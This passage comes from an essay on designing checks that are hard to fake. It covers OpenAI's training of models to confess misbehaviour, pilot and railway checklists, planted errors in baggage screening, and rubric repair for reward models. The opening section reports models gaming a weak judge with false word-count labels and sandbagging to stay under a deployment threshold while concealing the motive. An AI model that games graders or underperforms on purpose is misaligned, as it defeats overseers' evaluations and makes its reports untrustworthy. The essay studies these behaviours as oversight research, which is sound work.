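That would be a terrible way to regulate factories, because it removes the deterrent. OpenAI accepts the equivalent limitation for models and writes that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it." The training that produced DeepSeekMath-V2 also rewarded a model for reporting faults in its own proofs, but a faulty proof still lost most of the possible reward.

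OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as cheating, breaking instructions and making up facts. The headline result is a false-negative rate of 4.4%, meaning that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all responses, averaged across the evaluations. Because the total includes responses in which the model behaved well, this doesn't mean that it confessed to 95.6% of its misbehaviour.

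If *m* is the share of responses with misbehaviour, then

confession rate among misbehaviour cases = 1 − 0.044/*m*.

OpenAI's announcement describes confession as "very likely" after misbehaviour but gives no average rate for those cases. The rate can't be calculated from the 4.4% of responses in which the model misbehaved without confessing alone, because it also depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in half of all responses, it confessed in about 91% of those cases. If it misbehaved in a fifth, the rate was 78%, and if in a tenth, only 56%.

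For one experiment, OpenAI reports how often the model confessed after breaking its instructions. The researchers deliberately used a weak judge to grade both the answer and the confession. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge often accepted the label.

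As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the rules. Confessions became more accurate, even though the same weak judge scored them, and the model eventually confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the rules.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a judge that is easy to fool might still encourage honesty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution. Cheating is then the better way to earn the main reward. But admitting to the cheating is easy, and the judge can confirm it by looking at the place the model points to. The model earns more by confessing whenever

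P(judge accepts an honest confession) > P(judge accepts a false denial).

If a false denial convinces the judge half the time, an honest confession has to convince the judge more than half the time. The judge can be easy to fool, as long as the truth is more convincing than a lie.

This argument is plausible, and the word-count experiment supports it, but word counts are unusually easy to check. A judge that overlooks a sentence of the wrong length can probably confirm the problem once the model points it out. An admission that an argument rests on a doubtful assumption would be harder to confirm, and a judge might prefer a fluent defence of the assumption to the admission.

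Barak and colleagues also compared a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the training. Another model sorted the confessions by how clearly they acknowledged the behaviour that each test was meant to provoke. The trained model was much more likely to state that it had failed to meet an objective because of the behaviour when the behaviour had occurred. Training made little difference in the other cases, because the model had rarely confessed to behaviour that hadn't occurred.

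The biggest change was that confessions which had expressed uncertainty about the behaviour now clearly admitted it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from more definite answers rather than fewer false denials. A definite admission is still more useful, since a user who reads "I may not have followed every instruction" doesn't know what to fix.

Results worsened on one test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The instructions included a warning that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%. After training, the model often admitted giving wrong answers without explaining that it did so to stay under the threshold. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. But the motive is the most important part of such a confession, because without it, a deliberate wrong answer could pass for an ordinary mistake.

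Developers can also look for misbehaviour by having another model read the chain of thought. In tests of whether a monitor could detect what had influenced an answer, such as a hint, monitors given confessions often did worse than monitors given the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases. The tests didn't suit confessions perfectly, because a model can use a hint without breaking any instruction. Confessions work even when a model writes no reasoning, but they answer a fixed set of questions, so they may leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

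### Errors the model does not notice

A reward for honesty can make a model more willing to admit a fault, but the model has to notice the fault first. If it notices a share *n* of its failures and admits a share *a* of those, then

confession rate = *n* × *a*.

A model that honestly reports every failure it detects, but detects only 60% of its failures, will describe the other 40% as successes.

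Suppose a user asks for a company's sales in its last financial year, which ended in June, and the model reports sales for the calendar year instead. In its confession, the model lists "report last year's sales" as the objective and marks it as met, because it is still misunderstanding the request in the same way. Barak and colleagues see a possible advantage in having the same model write the confession with the same conversation in its input, since it may have access to reasoning that it never wrote down. But that access doesn't help if the reasoning contains no sign of a problem.

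OpenAI found that when a model failed to confess, it was almost always because it was confused by ambiguous instructions or hadn't realised it had made a mistake. Deliberate misbehaviour was easier to confess. A model that has rigged a test can point to the line of code that does it, but it has no similar evidence of having misunderstood a question.

Asking for a confession may still help a model find more errors, because it has to check the requirements one at a time. In OpenAI's example, the model's reasoning had already included the possibility that its word counts were wrong. In the confession, the model rechecked the first sentence, which didn't seem to have 12 words. Confessions resemble the specific prompts that helped people and models find errors on a second look, and they work best when the requirement is as easy to check as a word count.

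Training may not fix the errors that remain. The judge usually has no answer key, so developers can use the method on almost any task. But if the judge shares the model's misunderstanding, it will reward a confession that wrongly reports success. OpenAI also designed its tests to provoke cheating and broken instructions, which a model can often recognise. In everyday work, a larger share of errors are probably honest mistakes, such as misreading a cited article, so confessions may reveal a smaller share of all errors.

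## Designing checks that are hard to fake

To check whether a model reported sales for the wrong year, a user could ask for the first and last dates that the figures cover, rather than rely on the model to report the error. The model has to go back to the figures to answer, and the user can see the mistake from the dates even if the model's answer doesn't point it out.

The question about dates is useful because a real check and an empty one often produce different answers, whereas a tick looks the same either way. The table lists several practices meant to create such a difference or make one visible.

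| Practice | Failure it targets | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State the value found | Answering from habit | Observation and accident reports |
| Point and call | Slips in familiar tasks | Small laboratory trials |
| Attach evidence to each claim | Claims made without looking | Trials with one language model |
| Plant known errors | Missing errors that are rare | Laboratory trials |
| Vary or repair the criteria | Learning to satisfy a fixed list | Trials in training language models; reasoning alone for people |
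| Shorten the list | Skipping or rushing through items | Observation; reasoning alone for choosing what to drop |

### Stating the value

Many cockpit checklists let a pilot answer "set" or "checked". In a report to NASA's incident database, one pilot complained that these words are too easy to say without looking. The pilot proposed giving the reading itself, such as "Altimeters—30.10", and said this takes no longer. The first guideline in Degani and Wiener's *Cockpit Checklists* is likewise that a response should give the status or value of the item.

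A stated value also shows what the pilot is supposed to check. Berman and Dismukes describe a checklist where the answer to "hydraulics" was "Set and checked". That answer covered both the pump switches overhead and the pressure gauges on the front panel, and some pilots gave it after looking only at the switches. If the answer had included the pressure, they would have had to look at the gauges or make up a number.

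But people can also recite a value without reading it. Before Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed just after take-off from Dallas-Fort Worth, the second officer called "flaps" and the first officer replied "fifteen, fifteen, green light". According to AIN's *Best Practices in Checklist Design Account for Human Limitations* (2023), the indicators would have shown zero and no lights, because the crew hadn't extended the flaps. Investigators found that the reply came less than a second after the call.

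The first officer could answer "fifteen" from memory because it was the normal answer. An altimeter setting changes with the weather, so a pilot who repeats yesterday's number will probably be wrong. The rule to state values therefore protects best when people can't know the answer before they look. Degani and Wiener based it on watching crews, interviewing pilots and reading accident reports, but they didn't test whether crews who state values catch more errors.

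Repeating a message back also halved the rate of communication errors in an experiment reported by Nakamura, Kitamura and colleagues (2019) in *Prevent Communication Error By Talk-Back and Confirmation-Talk*. But this only tests whether the listener heard correctly. If a controller gives a train driver the wrong track number, the driver will repeat it and both will think it is right.

### Pointing and calling

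Japanese railway workers state what they see aloud and point at it. *JR gestures* (The Japan Times, 2008) describes a worker confirming that a valve is open. The worker looks at it, calls out "Valve open!", points at it with an exaggerated movement and calls "OK!" Pointing directs the worker's eyes to the right place, and the routine slows down an action that the worker might otherwise perform without thinking.

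The best-known figures come from Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto (1996), in *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"*. Participants pressed buttons in response to a display, 100 times in each of four conditions. They made 2.38 errors per 100 actions when they neither pointed nor called and 0.38 when they did both, a reduction of 84%. Pointing or calling alone also reduced errors, but by less.

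Those errors were slips in pressing a button, so the experiment shows that the method can prevent a person's own errors. It doesn't show that the method helps people find existing errors, which it would have to do to be useful in a checklist.

Later results are less impressive. In *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes* (Shinohara, Naito and colleagues, 2013), 20 people judged pairs of digits by a rule that could change from one pair to the next. Pointing at the cue for the rule and calling it out made them faster when the rule kept changing, but no more accurate. Only 2.5% of all responses were wrong, so accuracy had little room to improve.

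In *Does Finger Pointing Toward Drug Names Prevent Confusion Between Similar Names*, Mitobe and Higuchi (2016) had 16 people search for a drug among four names. Pointing at the names made people look at each one for longer, but it reduced errors only when the display contained exactly one similar name. Mitobe and Higuchi suggest that pointing helps mainly where errors are fairly common.

Pointing and calling takes time and effort. Shinohara and colleagues warn that operators who must do it for a large number of signals may become tired and rushed, which can cause new errors. Recommending the method also does not ensure that staff use it. Kyoto University Hospital's safety bulletin *京大病院医療安全情報77* (2015) reports a survey of department heads after a rise in mix-ups of patients and body parts. Of the 74 who answered one question, 58 said they recommended pointing and calling. On another question,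 40 said most of their staff did it and 26 said hardly any did.

Even workers who keep up the gesture may stop reading what they point at. A supervisor watching them point can't tell whether they noticed the valve's position.

### Attaching evidence to a claim

A log, test output or quoted passage can be inspected later, whereas pointing and calling usually leaves nothing to inspect. These records can also give the person or model doing the work new information.

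Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, tested a rule that required evidence before a language model's answer was accepted. Qwen3-32B received small tables and had to decide whether exactly one candidate met certain conditions. In 64 cases, the table lacked an entry that could change the answer. The instructions told the model to treat the missing entry as unknown and not to guess, and allowed it to look up the entry with one tool call.

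The model looked up the entry in 41 of the 64 cases. In 21 it gave a definite answer without looking, and in the other two it said the matter wasn't settled. A clear instruction placed right next to the task still failed in about a third of the cases.

A separate program then checked each definite answer by filling the gap with every permitted value in turn. If the correct answer depended on the value, the program fetched the real entry and gave it to the model. This added 21 lookups. The model corrected all ten of its wrong answers, raising accuracy from 54 to 64 out of 64, and kept the 11 that had been right by luck.

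Like the gates for self-review, this rule sends back only some answers, but it doesn't have to predict which are wrong. It sends back any answer that the visible evidence can't support, even if the answer happens to be correct, so the program doesn't need an answer key.

In a later experiment with 512 responses, Qwen3-32B gave 33 unsupported answers, and Bronder replayed each of them three ways. The model withdrew all 33 when the lookup returned an entry that undermined the answer, and kept all 33 when the entry supported it. It also kept all 33 when the reply had the same format and length but contained no information, so the evidence caused the withdrawals rather than the extra turn. It is encouraging that the model kept every answer the evidence supported, but a sample of 33 can't rule out a harm rate of up to about 9%.

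The second model in the study, Gemma 4, looked up the missing entry in all 512 of its responses. The rule would have corrected nothing there, so its value depends on how often a model skips the lookup.

These tasks made the check unusually easy to enforce. Each table marked the gap, the program could try every possible value, and the tool always returned a true entry. A manuscript doesn't mark the citations that its author never opened. Bronder also didn't measure how often the rule would require unnecessary lookups in ordinary work. The model kept its correct answers in 32 control cases where the table was already complete, but Bronder had deliberately supplied redundant evidence in 30 of them.

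Where an agent's software keeps a log, a program can add the list of opened files to the report, so the agent doesn't have to describe its own work. But the list can also become a formality, because an agent can open a file without reading much of it, as some did in OverclaimBench. A quoted passage is better evidence of reading, and a program can confirm that it appears in the source. Someone still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, because a genuine quotation can be irrelevant.

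### Planting known errors

An organisation can test a reviewer by planting some errors and counting how many the reviewer finds. Evidence that the reviewer looked at the work doesn't show whether they would have noticed an error.

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection. Software inserts stored images of guns, bombs or knives into the X-ray pictures of real luggage, then tells the screener that the image was artificial once they report it (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Supervisors can track each screener's detection rate. According to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, American screeners must retrain if their monthly results fall below a set standard.

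The records can reveal problems that a list of completed shifts would not. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for airport security research, cites a study in which screeners' detection began to decline after ten minutes when their workload was high.

Planted threats may also improve the search itself, because people miss more targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which targets appeared in either about 2% or 50% of images. When targets were rare, people were less willing to report one, decided sooner that there was nothing there, and looked at fewer objects. A screener who has just seen 200 harmless bags reasonably expects the next one to be harmless too, which makes a dangerous bag easier to miss.

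Even trained baggage screeners can miss more banned items when those items are rare. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which banned items were rare in three sets of bags, common in a fourth and rare again in the last. Screeners found a larger share of the items in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the last, though practice could explain some of that.

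Making people search more thoroughly has proved difficult. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts, including forced delays before answering and live feedback on which parts of the picture a person hadn't looked at. Filming people raised their overall detection rate, but rare targets remained harder to find than common ones.

In Becker and colleagues' third experiment, 32 people searched for a T or an O among similar letters. In one block, the researchers planted extra displays that always contained a target and showed people its location after they answered. Detection in the ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

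Eye tracking suggests why. People looked at about as many letters as before when there was no target, but they looked first at letters that resembled the target they had seen most often in the planted displays. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

A serious limitation of planting errors is that people may get better at finding only the kinds that were planted. In the second experiment, people who saw only one of the two targets in the planted displays got no better at finding the other. Similarly, an editor who plants references to nonexistent articles may train reviewers to find those but still miss a real article that doesn't support the claim. The planted errors need to cover the kinds that matter, but they don't have to be exact copies. An earlier experiment found a benefit when the planted guns and knives differed from the ones people were looking for.

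Planting on this scale also takes a lot of resources. In the second experiment, planted displays made up a quarter of the test block and doubled the share containing a target from 20% to 40%. An airport or journal would probably plant far fewer, which could reduce the benefit.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If a reviewer finds *k* of *n* planted errors and *m* real ones, then

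estimated number of real errors = *m* ÷ (*k*/*n*).

A reviewer who finds 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 real ones has a detection rate of 75%. That implies about 40 real errors, ten of them still in the text. But with only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 51% to 91%, which puts the number remaining between about 3 and 29. The estimate also assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to find. If the planted errors are more obvious, the estimated detection rate will be too high. The organiser also has to remove every planted error afterwards, including those the reviewer missed.

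### Changing the criteria

Reviewers may eventually learn to recognize planted errors, and models in training can learn what a fixed rubric rewards. Criteria such as "well-organized" are especially easy to exploit because they appear in the rubrics for many questions. Once a model learns that opening with a tidy bulleted summary satisfies the judge, it can get credit for organization on nearly every question.

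Rubric Dropout, which Yang and colleagues tested in their medical and science training, makes this less dependable. At each training step, it ignores a random 30% or 50% of the criteria when calculating the reward, but always keeps at least three. The model's responses to the same question are scored on the same subset so that they can be compared fairly. The judge still grades every criterion in a single call, so the method adds no grading work.

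Late in training, the stronger judge gave the 8-billion-parameter model average scores of 30.1% in medicine and 57.4% in science with half the criteria dropped, compared with 28.2% and 50.4% without dropout. Across three model sizes, the largest gains were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Scores were higher with dropout in 11 of the 12 comparisons and the same in the other.

But dropout only slowed the decline. In science, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with about 22 points in ordinary training. Ordinary training peaked at 67.5%, about ten points above the average score late in training with dropout, so stopping at the peak would have helped more. However, developers need a better judge than the one supplying the rewards to identify that peak.

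Dropout also does little about criteria that repeat each other. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped them together, which raised the stronger judge's scores further.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the rubric before training starts and can add missing criteria, which removing criteria at random can't do. One model writes a response meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect. For example, if the rubric for a question about France's capital requires only that the response name Paris, a response that adds that Paris is in Asia would get full marks. If a verifier gives the response full marks and a separate judge confirms the defect, another model rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the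 old one only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the rewrite kept the other valid criteria.

The cycle repeats up to seven times for each rubric. The researchers tested the finished rubrics on pairs of responses where one was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics picked the better one 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. When the models wrote sample responses without trying to exploit the rubric, accuracy was 72.8%, so the attempts to exploit it seem to have helped. Training with the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

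The repaired rubrics still ranked nearly a quarter of the pairs wrongly. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the attacks, judged the defects and repaired the rubrics. If it doesn't recognise a kind of error, it won't write attacks that use that error or add criteria against it. Repeating the cycle for every question also requires many more model calls than writing a rubric once.

The same idea could help with forms that people fill in, though the case for this rests on reasoning rather than evidence. Before introducing a form, a manager could ask a colleague to complete it convincingly without doing any of the work. If the colleague can do this in a minute, the form needs changing.

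### Shortening the list

Fixing a checklist tends to make it longer, and people handle long lists badly. Degani and Wiener found aircraft with as many as 76 items to check before starting the engines. Pilots complained of accidentally skipping items on long lists. To save time, some crews set the controls as they read the list, instead of setting them from memory first and then using the list to check, so they lost the second look.

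Berman and Dismukes saw the same thing on 60 flights. In 48 of the 194 deviations from checklist procedure, pilots skipped some or all of the set-up that was supposed to come before the check. Berman and Dismukes note that many people find it hard to make themselves check something carefully twice in a short time. They advise airlines to remove excessive repetition and specify which items need a second look.

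Degani and Wiener recommend dividing a long list into shorter ones and putting the most critical items first, before an interruption becomes likely. They would repeat only a few "killer items", such as the flaps, whose omission alone could cause a crash. Observation supports the account of the problem better than the proposed solution, since neither pair of researchers tested whether crews make fewer errors with a shorter list.

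Choosing which items to drop from a checklist is harder. Boeing left items off the 757's normal checklist if the aircraft's computer already monitored them. That saves attention, but automatic warnings can fail, as they did on Flight 1141 and on a Northwest Airlines flight that also took off without flaps.

A checklist item that has never caught an error may still be worth keeping. If it has caught nothing in 300 uses, it could still catch an error about once in 100 uses (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Whether to keep it depends on how much harm the error would do. A ten-second check of the flaps takes about 28 hours over 10,000 flights, which is well worth it to prevent one crash but would be too long to spend catching one badly formatted page number.

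The item may also have caught nothing because people tick it without doing the check. Planting an error first, in a simulator if a real one would be dangerous, can distinguish such an item from an unnecessary one.

### Rewriting "Have you verified all sources?"

This question fails in most of the ways described so far. One tick covers every citation, "verified" could mean anything from opening an article to reading it, and the expected answer is always yes.

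A better version could read: "For each citation, copy the passage you are relying on and give its location. State whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. If you couldn't get the source, say so. Record any change you made." Here is how an author might complete it for a claim about pointing and calling.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim in the draft | Pointing and calling cuts railway accidents by 85% |
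| Supporting passage | "The combination of pointing and calling reduced mistakes by almost 85 percent." |
| Location | The Japan Times, paragraph on the railway institute's research |
| Does it support the claim? | Partly. The passage is about mistakes in a simple task, not accidents |
| Change made | Replaced "railway accidents" with "mistakes in a simple task" |

The author had to find the passage, and seeing it next to the claim exposed the error. The form also lets an author say that they couldn't find a supporting passage, and an editor should treat that answer as a reason to fix the sentence rather than a mark against the author.

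After the author submits the form, the editor picks five citations at random and opens the sources. If ten of the 40 entries are false or don't support the claim, the sample has a 78% chance of including at least one. If only two are bad, the chance falls to 24%. Sampling is therefore good at exposing an author who invented much of the form, but it won't find every isolated mistake.

The new form also makes cheating less attractive. In the earlier example, a false tick saved 19 minutes, and the penalty had to be worth more than 95 minutes to deter it. If finding a plausible passage to copy takes 15 minutes, the author saves only five of the 20 minutes that a real check takes. At the same risk of getting caught, the penalty then has to be worth more than 25 minutes.

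At 20 minutes per citation, completing the form for a paper with 40 citations takes over 13 hours. A journal could limit the form to the claims on which the paper's argument depends, but the other claims would then go unchecked.

The rewritten item could also become less effective over time. Authors may copy a sentence that sounds supportive and ignore the qualification after it. They may also have a language model fill in the form, and a program can then catch invented quotations but not irrelevant ones. The greatest danger is that editors stop opening the sources. Similarly, nobody compared the ARRIVE checklists with the manuscripts, and the papers hardly improved.

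The case for the design as a whole rests on reasoning, though some of its parts have better support. Gujarat's backchecks, for example, were part of a successful field trial, but pollution readings are easier to repeat than judgements about a text. A journal could test the form by randomly giving authors either the old question or the new one. People who don't know which question each author received could then count the citation errors in both groups' papers.
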